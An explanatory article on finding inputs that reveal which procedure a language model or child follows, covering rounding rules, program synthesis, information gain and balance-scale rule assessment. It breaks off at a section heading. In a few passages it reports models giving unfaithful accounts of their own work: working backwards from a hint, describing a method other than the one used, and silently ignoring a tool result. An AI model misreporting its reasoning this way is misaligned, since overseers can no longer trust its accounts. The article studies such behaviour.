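# Discriminating test inputs for identifying which algorithm a language model is running

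## What it means to identify a procedure from its outputs

Two people can reach the same answer to a sum by different methods, and so can two computer programs. Someone who sees only the answers can sometimes work out which method produced them by asking questions on which the methods would give different answers. Psychologists have used this technique on children, and computer scientists have used it on programs. Researchers now apply it to language models such as Claude. It suits them because nobody writes a language model's methods by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude learned its own strategies for solving problems during training and that its developers do not understand most of them.

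Three rules for rounding to a whole number illustrate the technique. *Half-up* rounds to the nearest whole number and sends exact halves upward. *Half-to-even* does the same, except that it sends exact halves to the even neighbour. *Truncation* drops everything after the decimal point. All three are used in practice. Amos explains in *How to Round Numbers in Python* that Python's built-in rounding function follows half-to-even, so it turns 2.5 into 2. Test programs quoted in Python-Dev's *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior* print 3 for the same number in Java, Go and Rust. From 1982, the Vancouver Stock Exchange truncated its new index to three decimal places at every recalculation, thousands of times a day. After 22 months the index stood at about 525, when ordinary rounding would have put it near 1,099.

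Each rule is a *candidate procedure*, meaning an explicitly written algorithm or rule that the tester thinks the system may be following. A *prediction table* sets out what each candidate would answer:

| Candidate procedure | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-up | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Half-to-even | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Truncation | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Half-up rounding, half-to-even rounding and truncation all turn 2.3 into 2, so testing 2.3 can't show which rule is in use. An input like this, on which all candidates give the same output, is an *agreement input*. A *discriminating input* is one on which at least two candidates give different outputs. Both 2.5 and 3.5 qualify. For 2.5, half-up gives 3 and the other two rules give 2. For 3.5, truncation gives 3 and the other two give 4. Testing both is enough to tell the three rules apart, but testing only one may not be. When there are many candidates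 and a huge space of inputs, finding the most informative input is itself a search problem, and program synthesis researchers have built methods for it.

### Why accuracy does not identify a procedure

Suppose a teacher marks a test on rounding to whole numbers using the half-up rule. A pupil who rounds halves to the nearest even number gives a different answer only for exact halves with an even whole part, such as 2.5 and 4.5. These make up one in twenty numbers with one decimal place and one in two hundred with two. On a long test of random two-decimal numbers, the pupil would score about 99.5 per cent, and the teacher would probably attribute the wrong answers to carelessness.

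Another pupil rounds exact halves to the *odd* neighbour. On one-decimal numbers this pupil scores 95 per cent, the same as the half-to-even pupil, but the two have no errors in common. For example, this pupil gets 3.5 and 5.5 wrong, while the half-to-even pupil gets them right.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this observation into a measure, which they used to compare people with image-recognition networks. They call it error consistency. It starts from the share of trials on which two systems are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and discounts the overlap that chance alone would produce. For two independent systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the chance overlap is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the measure is

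κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The two pupils agree on 90 per cent of trials, slightly less than the 90.5 per cent expected by chance from two unrelated solvers, so κ is about −0.05.

Some images in the experiments combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These are discriminating inputs because a viewer who relies on shape will name a different object from a viewer who relies on texture. On these images, the consistency between different people's errors was κ = 0.331, while the consistency between people's errors and those of ResNet-50, a standard network, was only 0.068. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. They also point out that the comparison needs systems that are neither perfect nor guessing. If a tester asks a strong language model only easy questions, it may make no errors to compare.

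An error is useful evidence when some candidates predict it and others do not. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, express this kind of reasoning with Bayes' rule. Each candidate starts with a prior probability. After each observed answer, the tester multiplies that probability by one if the candidate predicts the answer and by zero if it does not, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the three rounding rules start at one third each, the answer 2 to the question 2.3 changes nothing, because all three predict it. The answer 3 to the question 3.5, wrong by the teacher's key, raises truncation's probability to one, because only truncation predicts it.

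A right answer can also identify the procedure. Rounding 2.5 to 3 is correct by the key, and only half-up predicts it. Wrong answers are more often useful because the candidates on a tester's list usually all get ordinary cases right, so a right answer seldom rules any of them out. A wrong answer that no candidate predicts, such as 7 for 3.5, suggests a slip or a procedure missing from the list.

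If a solver sometimes slips, one mismatched answer does not rule it out, so multiplying its probability by zero is too strict. Suppose a truncating solver answers 3 in 95 cases out of 100 when given 3.5, and a careless half-up solver does so in 5. A single answer of 3 multiplies the odds of truncation over half-up rounding by 19. An answer that both solvers give equally often does not change the odds.

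### What outputs cannot settle

Two procedures are *behaviourally equivalent* when they give the same output on every input considered, whatever their inner steps. For example, quicksort splits a list around a chosen element and sorts the two parts, while mergesort sorts two halves and then joins them, but both return the same ordered list. Geirhos and colleagues use this pair to show that similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey of methods for detecting what language a text is in, treats two methods as the same if they always produce the same results from the same inputs. The survey contrasts this with a scheme by Yanofsky, in which programs implement algorithms and algorithms implement functions, so that quicksort and mergesort are two algorithms for one function. In Yanofsky's terms, an output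 test can identify the function but cannot distinguish between algorithms that implement it.

Whether two rounding rules can be told apart depends on which inputs are considered. Half-up rounds −2.5 to −2, while the common variant that rounds halves away from zero gives −3. The two rules agree on all positive numbers, so a tester who uses only positive numbers cannot tell them apart.

Two procedures that are mathematically equivalent can also give different outputs on a computer. Early versions of Python rounded by adding one half and dropping the fraction. For positive numbers, this is the same as rounding half up if the arithmetic is exact, but computers store such numbers with limited precision. According to a developer's comment on Python's issue tracker, the method gave the wrong answer for 4503599627370497.0 because the computer had to round the sum before dropping the fraction. Every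 rule in the table returns that number unchanged because it is already whole, but adding a half and dropping the fraction returns 4503599627370498. The error is a strong clue to the code that produced it, though someone who had listed only the three rules would class the number as an agreement input.

No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on every input, a result that Chan and Cotterell take from Rice (1953). They therefore define equivalence relative to a stated population of inputs: a program counts as equivalent to the target if the chance of a disagreement, on an input drawn from that population, is at most some small ε. In practice they check agreement on a random sample of N inputs. If a program had prior probability p and matches the target on all N, then with probability at least 1 − δ its rate of disagreement is no higher than

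(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

Random testing can be slow to separate the rounding rules half-up and half-to-even, which differ on only one two-decimal number in two hundred. With three equally likely candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the rate of disagreement is about 4.1 divided by the number of random inputs, so the tester needs roughly 820 of them before the bound falls below one in two hundred. The input 2.5 separates the two rules in one test.

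A second limit is that output tests can only choose among the candidates that someone has listed. Consider *half-down*, which rounds to the nearest whole number and sends exact halves downward. On 2.3, 2.5 and 3.5 it gives 2, 2 and 3, the same as the truncation row of the table. A tester who had not thought of half-down would see a perfect fit and name the wrong rule. The input 2.8 would have exposed the mistake, since half-down gives 3 and truncation gives 2, but the original table gives no reason to try it. The round-half-to-odd pupil is easier to catch, because answering 3 to both 2.5 and 3.5 matches no row. Chan and Cotterell state that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that diverge on other inputs.

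### How a language model differs from a program under test

Chan and Cotterell assume that the program under test is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Language models do not satisfy this assumption because, at each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A *sample* is one complete response drawn from the model for a given prompt.

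A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If a model asked to round 2.5 gives "3" a probability of 80 per cent and "2" a probability of 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 67 to 33 at 2. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so "2" never appears.

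Commercial services are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of 0, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Willison (2025) relays the explanation that server load varies, which changes how many requests a server processes together, and this is enough to change some results. A single response is therefore only one sample, at any temperature.

Variation between samples may have a deeper cause than chance in the choice of words. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe a model's responses to reasoning problems as a blend of several strategies, with the input influencing which strategy the model uses. For a finite list of candidates, the idea comes to

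p(y | x) = w₁(x) p₁(y | x) + w₂(x) p₂(y | x) + …

where x is the prompt, y is the response and each pₖ is the spread of responses that procedure k would give. A *mixture over procedures* is a response distribution of this kind, in which different procedures handle different samples or different inputs. The *mixing weight* wₖ(x) is the share of samples in which the model uses procedure k on input x. *Within-procedure noise* is variation that comes from slips or random choices inside a single procedure.

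The same outputs can fit more than one breakdown into procedures and errors. If a model rounds 2.5 to 3 in 70 of 100 samples and to 2 in the other 30, it may be using half-up in 70 and half-to-even in 30, or it may be using half-up every time and making an error in 30. Altabaa and Lafferty encounter the general problem that many decompositions reproduce nearly the same overall distribution, including one in which the supposed strategy variable has no effect. Distinguishing a mixture of procedures from errors takes repeated samples on several well-chosen inputs. Self-consistency voting returns only the most frequent answer, here 3, so it discards the evidence needed to make this distinction.

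The wording of the prompt can also change the procedure. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematical problem and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps that led to it. The test input is therefore the whole prompt, not just the number in it. A request to round 2.5 might well bring out different rules on a school worksheet and in a Python script, and a tester who changes both the number and the wording cannot tell which change mattered.

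A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not a reliable guide to the procedure it used, and neither is the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 internally and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The answer alone could not have revealed this mismatch, because both methods give 95. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and proposed another unfamiliar method, in which the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices.

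Visible steps can mislead in simpler ways too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that called a calculator, received a wrong result, silently ignored it and reported the correct answer. The problem was easy enough for the model to have computed the answer itself. In another case, a model had memorised a problem with an incorrect label in training, so it repeatedly stated the wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one.

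### What "running an algorithm" means

From here on, a model "runs" an algorithm when its outputs, including its characteristic errors, match those the algorithm would produce over a stated range of inputs. The definition includes errors because the candidate algorithms tend to give the same correct answers. It includes a range because a model may round half to even on short positive decimals and do something else on long or negative ones.

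Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply a similar standard to a more contested word, "belief." They ask whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and read as a degree of belief, lets an observer predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that it does so usefully for highly capable models. In both cases, the description must predict answers the tester has not yet seen, not just fit those already collected.

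Under this definition, a model could count as running the school method of addition even if its internal computation looked nothing like carrying. Some readers will find that too weak, and it is a real limitation. But a claim about inner steps needs evidence from inside the model, and that evidence is also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers report that their method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, and takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words. A claim about outputs is narrower and much easier to check. For example, anyone with access to the model can test the claim "Asked in these words to round positive numbers with one decimal place, the model follows half-to-even", starting with 2.5.

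## Finding distinguishing inputs in program synthesis

With only three rounding rules to compare, anyone who considers exact halves will soon think of 2.5. Finding an input by hand fails when there are millions of candidates and nobody has listed them all. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, routinely face this problem because users often describe the program they want by giving a few inputs with the correct outputs, and many different programs usually fit. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) had a computer search for both the programs and the inputs that separate them. Papers in this field call a discriminating input a *distinguishing input*.

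### A loop that looks for disagreement

The method needs a library of components, such as subtraction or a logical AND, from which it can build programs. It also needs an *oracle*, meaning anything that returns the correct output for whatever input it receives. A person who knows what the program should do can serve as the oracle, and so can an existing program that is too tangled to read. The loop runs as follows:

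1. Find a program P₁ that fits all the examples collected so far.
2. Search for a second program P₂ that also fits them all, together with an input x for which P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x).
3. If the search succeeds, ask the oracle for the output at x and add it to the examples.
4. Discard every program that disagrees with the new example and go back to step 1.
5. If no such P₂ and x exist, stop and return P₁.

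Jha (2011), in *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION*, illustrates the method on strings of bits. The task is to clear the lowest run of 1s, which means turning the rightmost unbroken group of 1s into 0s. Here are three candidates, with their outputs on three strings:

| Candidate procedure | Formula | 01000 | 00110 | 10110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the lowest 1 | x AND (x − 1) | 00000 | 00100 | 10100 |
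| Clear the lowest run of 1s | ((x OR (x − 1)) + 1) AND x | 00000 | 00000 | 10000 |
| Always zero | x − x | 00000 | 00000 | 00000 |

Subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and any 0s below it into 1s, so 00110 becomes 00101. AND keeps a 1 only where both strings have one, which leaves 00100. The second formula uses OR, which keeps a 1 wherever either string has one, so it fills in the 0 below the run of 1s and gives 00111. Adding 1 then carries past the run and gives 01000, which shares no 1s with the original string, so the final AND gives 00000.

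Suppose the first example is 01000 → 00000, which all three candidates fit. If the search picks "clear the lowest 1" as P₁, it might return "clear the lowest run" as P₂, with 00110 as the input. The oracle answers 00000, which eliminates P₁. "Always zero" also predicts 00000, so the loop needs a second round. The search then returns 10110, an input on which the two remaining candidates differ. The oracle answers 10000, which leaves only "clear the lowest run", and the loop stops.

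Examples chosen by hand can easily miss the difference. Alur's *Syntax-Guided Program Synthesis* specifies the same task, clearing the lowest run of 1s, with the examples 00101 → 00100, 01010 → 01000 and 10110 → 10000. In the first two strings the lowest run is a single 1, so "clear the lowest 1" fits them equally well. Only 10110 separates the two procedures. They give the same output on 17 of the 32 five-bit strings, which are the agreement inputs for this pair.

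A constraint solver does the search in step 2. It takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. *Oracle Guided Program Synthesis* (Padhye and Aldrich, 2021) explains how to describe an unknown program to such a solver. Whole-number variables record which line each component occupies and which earlier line supplies each of its inputs. The conditions require that each line holds one component, that no line uses a value before the program has computed it, and that the program reproduces every example. To find a rival, the solver needs a second set of these variables, an unknown input x and the condition that the two programs give different outputs on x. If the solver proves that these conditions have no solution, every program that still fits the examples gives the same outputs on all inputs, a guarantee that random testing cannot provide.

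Jha reports that the loop needed only a few rounds of questions in experiments. His tool, Brahma, produced the four-operation formula in the second row of the table rather than a slower program that steps through the string bit by bit. He also used the method to recover readable versions of deliberately obscured code, some of it from the Conficker and MyDoom viruses.

The final program is unique only among programs the library can express. If the library lacks a necessary component, the loop may end with no program, or with a wrong one that fits the tested inputs. Jha therefore adds a single query to a second oracle, which checks whether the finished program is correct but takes more work to consult than the first.

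Other synthesis methods repeatedly propose a program, check it against a full specification and use any counterexample to improve the next proposal. Someone studying a language model cannot do this, because no specification of the model's procedure exists. But they can always get another answer from the model, and the loop of Jha and colleagues needs little more than that.

### Choosing the most informative input

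The loop accepts any input on which two fitting programs disagree. If answers are expensive, it pays to choose an input that splits the candidates as evenly as possible. *Expected information gain* measures how well an input does this. It starts from the entropy of the candidates' probabilities,

H = Σ pₖ log₂(1/pₖ),

which measures uncertainty in bits. Three equally likely rounding rules have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The expected information gain of an input is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

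If half-up, half-to-even and truncation are equally likely, the answer for the input 2.5 is 3 with probability one third, which leaves only half-up and no uncertainty. With probability two thirds the answer is 2, which leaves half-to-even and truncation equally likely, or one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty therefore falls from 1.585 bits to 0.667, so the input yields 0.918 bits of information. The input 2.3 yields none, because all three rules return 2.

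Chan and Cotterell prove that, for deterministic programs, the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted answers. A tester can therefore calculate it from a single column of the prediction table. For example, predictions that split one third to two thirds give 0.918 bits, regardless of which rules produced them.

The information gained from an input depends on the answers already seen. At the start, 3.5 also gives 0.918 bits. Once 2.5 has returned 2, only half-to-even and truncation remain. Testing 3.5 then gives a full bit because it separates these two rules, while 4.5 gives nothing because both turn it into 4.

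A *greedy* tester always asks the question with the highest gain at that moment. This may not produce the shortest series of questions, because a slightly less informative question can sometimes make the next one more informative. Chan and Cotterell cite a 2004 result by Dasgupta that, for a finite list of candidates, the greedy rule needs on average at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the smallest prior probability on the list. For three equally likely rules that factor is about 4.4, so the guarantee is loose.

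### Composite inputs

No single number can separate all three rounding rules. Half-up and half-to-even differ only on exact halves. When they differ, one rounds up and the other rounds down, so truncation must agree with one of them. *A theory of formal synthesis via inductive learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2017) connects this kind of limit with the *teaching dimension* of a set of candidates, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the answer needs to single out the hardest candidate. For these three rules, with one number per example, the teaching dimension is two, because singling out half-to-even takes two examples, such as 2.5 to rule out half-up and 3.5 to rule out truncation.

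A *composite input* avoids the limit by putting several tests into one question. For example, the tester can ask for 2.5 and 3.5 to be rounded to whole numbers and then added:

| Test input | Half-up | Half-to-even | Truncation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.918 bits |
| Round 2.5 and 3.5, then add | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1.585 bits |

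If a program never makes mistakes, one composite answer is enough to identify its algorithm. A language model or a child, however, can make a mistake in either of the two roundings or in the addition. If each of these three steps is correct 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are correct only about 86 per cent of the time.

Some of these mistakes also produce another rule's answer. Suppose a half-up solver rounds each number the wrong way 5 per cent of the time and always adds correctly. In 9.5 per cent of responses, it makes exactly one wrong rounding and gives 6, the half-to-even answer. Asking for the two roundings separately, instead of only their sum, would help the tester spot half of these mistakes, because they produce the answers 3 and 3, which no rule in the table predicts.

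This sum also fails to distinguish a half-to-even solver from one that adds 2.5 and 3.5 without rounding, because both get 6. Asking for ten times the first rounded number plus the second would fix this. The three rules would then give 34, 24 and 23, the rounded pair 3 and 3 would give 33, and a solver that didn't round would give 28.5. However, the harder arithmetic would introduce other mistakes.

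### Candidates written by a language model

The constraint-solving method needs a fixed library of components. Chan and Cotterell remove that restriction by having a language model write the candidate programs in Python. They prompt the model with the available examples, sample 64 programs, and use the probability the model assigns to each program as its prior.

The algorithm compares the programs on a fixed set of test inputs, 64 in the main experiments, and groups programs with identical outputs into one class. In each round, it picks the test input with the highest expected information gain, queries the oracle for the output on that input, and sets the weight of every program whose output differs to zero. It stops when one class holds more than half of the probability.

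When too few programs still have weight, the language model writes new ones, with the oracle's answers added to its prompt. The added answers make the model more likely to write programs that fit them. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the algorithm multiplies each new program's weight by its probability under the original prompt and divides by its probability under the new one.

Chan and Cotterell also bound the number of questions. An answer is guaranteed to carry at least log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability of the most likely answer. If every answer carries at least γ bits and the target's class starts with a probability p of no more than one half, the algorithm stops after at most

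⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. The half brackets mean rounding down. For the rounding rules, p is one third and the question 2.5 guarantees 0.585 bits, so the bound is two questions. For a target with a prior of one in a hundred and answers worth at least 0.7 bits, it is nine. The bound does not grow directly as the tester demands a closer match, whereas random testing needs ever more answers. The set of test inputs does have to grow, because it must contain an input that reveals the difference, but the oracle answers only the few that the algorithm selects.

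The algorithm can stop on the wrong program. It returns a wrong class exactly when some class with a higher prior than the target's fits every answer so far. For example, a tester of the rounding rules who began with 60 per cent confidence in half-up would, under this stopping rule, announce half-up without asking anything.

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 1,114 hidden Python functions, between 2 and 74 lines long, taken from three existing collections of programming problems. A language model sees a few examples of what a function does and can then request the function's output on inputs that the model chooses. It can also submit a program and receive a counterexample if the program is wrong. The model gets a fixed number of each kind of request. Chan and Cotterell used a version that gives all the functions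 the same generic name, so that a name like "sort_list" cannot reveal what a function does.

They compared their algorithm with CodeARC's own agent, a language model that picks its own inputs and decides for itself when to stop. Each could see up to 30 examples per function. The agent could also submit two programs for checking along the way, while the algorithm submitted only its final program. With one example to start from, the averages were as follows:

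| Language model | Agent: examples seen | Agent: accuracy | Algorithm: examples seen | Algorithm: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.03 | 13.4% | 15.81 | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.59 | 13.0% | 12.88 | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.55 | 14.9% | 9.00 | 23.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 11.12 | 25.0% | 10.84 | 33.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13.35 | 6.3% | 5.90 | 24.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 16.22 | 23.9% | 13.53 | 17.1% |

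The largest saving was about 10.5 examples, with Qwen 2.5 7B. The largest gain in accuracy was with Olmo 3 7B, which rose from 11.3 to 33.2 per cent when both methods started with ten examples. With Ministral 8B, the algorithm was less accurate than the agent. All six models are small, and even the best results leave most functions unidentified.

Runs that returned a program used 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average. The averages in the table are higher because in many runs none of the sampled programs matched the oracle's answers, and those runs appear to count as having used all 30 examples.

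The control experiments suggest that well-chosen questions mainly save effort. Depending on the model, the greedy rule's questions guaranteed between 0.70 and 0.99 bits of information each, against 0.31 to 0.52 for questions chosen at random or to look unlike earlier ones. Yet the greedy rule saved only about one example per run compared with random choice, and accuracy differed by at most about six points between selection rules. For Qwen 2.5 32B, random questions gave slightly better accuracy, at 35.3 per cent.

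Asking some questions did help. With no questions, Qwen 2.5 32B had an accuracy of 21.7 per cent when the algorithm returned a program from the most probable class. Accuracy rose only to 22.4 per cent when a control sampled 112 programs, about as many as the full algorithm uses, and returned one from the largest class that fitted the starting example. When Chan and Cotterell gave all fitting programs equal weight in another control, accuracy did not change significantly, but the algorithm needed more examples.

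Most failures came from the candidate programs and their priors. Depending on the model, 13 to 49 per cent of runs ended because no sampled program fitted the answers. In another 34 to 63 per cent, the algorithm settled on a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell trace many of these errors to overconfidence in the language models' priors. The class with the highest prior probability was the right one far less often than that probability implied, and the algorithm then stopped before making the query that would have exposed the mistake. Defining the classes with more test inputs made the algorithm settle on the target less often, but when it did, the program was more likely to be correct.

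Li and colleagues published S* in 2025 as a way to choose, without an oracle, among several programs that a language model has written for the same problem. S* asks a language model for an input on which two of the programs should differ, runs both on it, and has a language model judge which output is right. They report that S* raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench to 85.7 per cent, close to the 88.5 per cent of OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, and that GPT-4o mini with S* beat o1-preview by 3.7 per cent. These figures do not isolate the effect of the distinguishing inputs, because S* also lets the model revise its programs after seeing how they run.

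### When the answers come from a language model

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle always answers correctly, and Chan and Cotterell leave noisy users to future work. A tester who uses a language model as the oracle has to allow for slips. If the model slips on 5 per cent of questions, a tester who eliminates candidates after one mismatch will discard the right one about 10 per cent of the time within two questions and 40 per cent within ten. The adaptation below is derived from Bayes' rule and is not in either paper.

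The first change replaces the yes-or-no match with a likelihood. Let fₖ(x) be the answer that candidate k predicts for input x, let e be the rate of slips, and let m be the number of other answers that a slip might plausibly produce. Then

p(y | x, k) = 1 − e if y = fₖ(x), and e/m otherwise.

The tester uses this value in Bayes' rule in place of one or zero. With e = 0, the rule reduces to strict elimination. With any larger e, no candidate's probability reaches zero, so the tester needs a different stopping rule, such as stopping when one candidate's probability exceeds 99 per cent.

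The formula for expected information gain changes too. With noisy answers, some of the variation comes from slips and says nothing about the procedure, so the tester has to subtract it:

gain(x) = H(answers at x) − Σ pₖ H(answers at x if the model follows k).

If the model slips 5 per cent of the time, always giving the other neighbouring whole number, the gain from 2.5 falls from 0.918 to about 0.65 bits. Without the subtraction, a tester would favour questions that are just hard. A sum so long that the model guesses at random produces widely varying answers, but they cannot show which rounding rule the model uses.

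The composite question also loses some of its advantage. With the same slip rate for each rounding and perfect addition, it yields about 1.08 bits. Asking for the two roundings in separate prompts yields about 1.17 bits in total but requires a second response. The composite question is still the better choice if the tester can get only one response, though mistakes in the addition would reduce its advantage.

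Repeating a question reduces the effect of occasional slips, but it can also make a poor explanation look certain. Suppose a model is asked to round 2.5 ten times and answers 3 seven times and 2 three times. With a 5 per cent slip rate, each 3 multiplies the odds of half-up over half-to-even by 19 and each 2 divides them by 19, which gives odds of about 130,000 to one for half-up. But a half-up solver with that slip rate would make three or more slips in ten samples only about 1 per cent of the time, so although half-up fits better than half-to-even, neither fits well.

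For this reason, the list of hypotheses should include mixtures. A model that used half-up 70 per cent of the time and half-to-even otherwise, with the same slip rate, would be about 25 times as likely to produce these ten answers as one that always used half-up. This factor overstates the support for the mixture because the 70 per cent was chosen to match the data. Averaging over all possible mixing weights, treated as equally likely, reduces the factor to about ten. Estimating the weights takes more samples and more kinds of input.

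The tester also needs an independent estimate of the slip rate, to check whether the model is rounding half up but slipping 30 per cent of the time. Agreement inputs can provide that estimate. Half-up and half-to-even both round 3.5 to 4, so any other answer is a slip or a sign of a missing candidate. The input 3.5 is a fairer check than 2.3 because, like 2.5, it is an exact half. If the model answers 4 in 98 of 100 samples, a 30 per cent slip rate on 2.5 is hard to believe. The tester should then try 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 as well, because results on 2.5 alone could reflect a habit peculiar to that number.

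## Diagnosing the rules children use on balance-scale and subtraction problems

In 1976 the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler published *rule assessment*, a method for identifying the procedure behind a child's error-prone answers. He developed it further in 1981. He compared each child's answers with a table of the answers predicted by each rule on a short list. According to *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007), Siegler took his candidate rules from interviews with children, then designed problems to distinguish the rules without asking children for explanations.

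### The balance scale

A balance scale is a beam on a central pivot, with pegs at equal distances along each arm. The experimenter holds the beam still and places equally heavy weights on one peg on each side. The child predicts whether the left side will go down, the right side will go down or the beam will stay level. The correct answer depends on torque, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot. Siegler proposed four rules:

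- **Rule I:** Compare only the number of weights. If they are equal, answer "balance".
- **Rule II:** Compare the number of weights. If they are equal, compare the distances.
- **Rule III:** Always consider both, and guess when one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance.
- **Rule IV:** Calculate the torque on each side and compare.

He used six types of problem. In the table, "5 at 2" means five weights on the second peg from the pivot, and the percentages are the accuracy each rule predicts.

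| Problem type | Left | Right | Correct answer | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | Balance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight | 4 at 2 | 2 at 2 | Left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance | 3 at 4 | 3 at 2 | Left | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict-weight | 5 at 2 | 2 at 4 | Left | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1 | 2 at 4 | Right | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
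| Conflict-balance | 4 at 2 | 2 at 4 | Balance | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The pattern of right and wrong answers matches the one Jansen and colleagues describe. Guessing among three answers gives a 33 per cent chance of being correct. Filion and Sirois (2021) also use this figure in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*.

The most telling prediction is that children using Rule III should do worse on conflict-weight problems than children using the simpler Rules I and II. In the example, the torques are 10 on the left and 8 on the right. A child who looks only at the weights correctly picks the left. A child using Rule III also notices that the weights on the right are further out, doesn't know how to combine the two facts, and guesses. If children simply got better at balance problems with age, we wouldn't expect this drop.

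Rules II and III have the same expected total score on a test with equal numbers of the three conflict types, so only a breakdown by problem type separates them. Both rules get every non-conflict problem right. On the conflict problems, Rule II gets one third right by always choosing the heavier side, and Rule III gets one third right on average by guessing.

### Assigning children to rules

Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well (1986), in *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam*, describe Siegler's 1976 experiment. He gave 30 problems to 120 children, from kindergarten to the last year of high school. Some had first experimented with a scale or watched it tip, but this made little difference to their later answers. Twelve of the 30 problems involved no conflict and 18 did. Siegler assigned a child to Rule III if the child met three conditions:

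- fewer than 26 correct answers out of 30
- at least 10 correct answers on the 12 non-conflict problems
- more than four answers on the 18 conflict problems that departed from simply choosing the heavier side.

He could assign 107 of the 120 children to one of the four rules. Rule I predicted the answers of 23 of the 30 children aged five and six, and Rule III predicted the answers of 48 of the 90 older children. Only five of the 30 oldest, aged 16 and 17, used Rule IV.

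Siegler did not tell the children whether their answers were right, which matters because feedback can change the rule a tester is trying to identify. In an experiment with 420 participants, Jansen and colleagues found that giving the correct answer after a mistake led children using Rules I and II to change their approach. Two weeks later, the change had lasted only in those who started with Rule I.

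Later researchers objected that cut-offs like Siegler's were arbitrary. Children make slips, so no rule will match every answer, but the theory gives no basis for choosing how many mismatches to allow. Suppose a tester accepts a rule if it predicts at least 26 of 30 answers. A child who follows the rule will pass about 82 per cent of the time if they slip on one problem in ten, but only about 26 per cent of the time if they slip on one in five.

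Filion and Sirois avoided a cut-off by assigning each child to the rule whose predictions were closest to the child's answers. This method assigns every child a rule, even when none fits well.

### Latent class analysis

Rindskopf suggested a different solution in 1987, *latent class analysis*. It assumes that children belong to a number of hidden groups, or classes, and that everyone in a class has the same probability of giving each answer to a particular problem. The probability of a full set of answers a₁, a₂, …, a_J is

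p(a₁, a₂, …, a_J) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ₁(a₁) pₖ₂(a₂) … pₖJ(a_J),

where πₖ is the share of children in class k and pₖⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that a child in that class gives answer aⱼ to problem j. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within a class, a slip on one problem does not make a slip on another more likely. A typical analysis works as follows:

1. Start with one class and find the answer probabilities that best fit the data.
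2. Compare how many children the model expects to give each combination of answers with how many actually did.
3. If the fit is poor, add another class and repeat. Penalise extra classes, so that the model does not add them just to fit chance variation.
4. Compare the classes with the candidate rules. For example, children in a class that nearly always answers "balance" on distance problems and picks the heavier side on conflict problems are probably using Rule I with a few slips.
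5. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each child belongs to each class.

Researchers can also specify the classes in advance and test whether they fit.

The method can separate guessing from a mixture of consistent rules because it uses each child's combination of answers. Suppose 90 children answer two conflict problems. If everyone guesses, each of the nine possible pairs of answers should come from about ten children. If instead 30 children always choose the heavier side, 30 always choose the side with the greater distance and 30 always answer "balance", the answers to each problem still split evenly three ways, but only three pairs occur, each from 30 children. A model with one class fits the answers in the first case, but the second case requires three classes.

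### What Rule III contained

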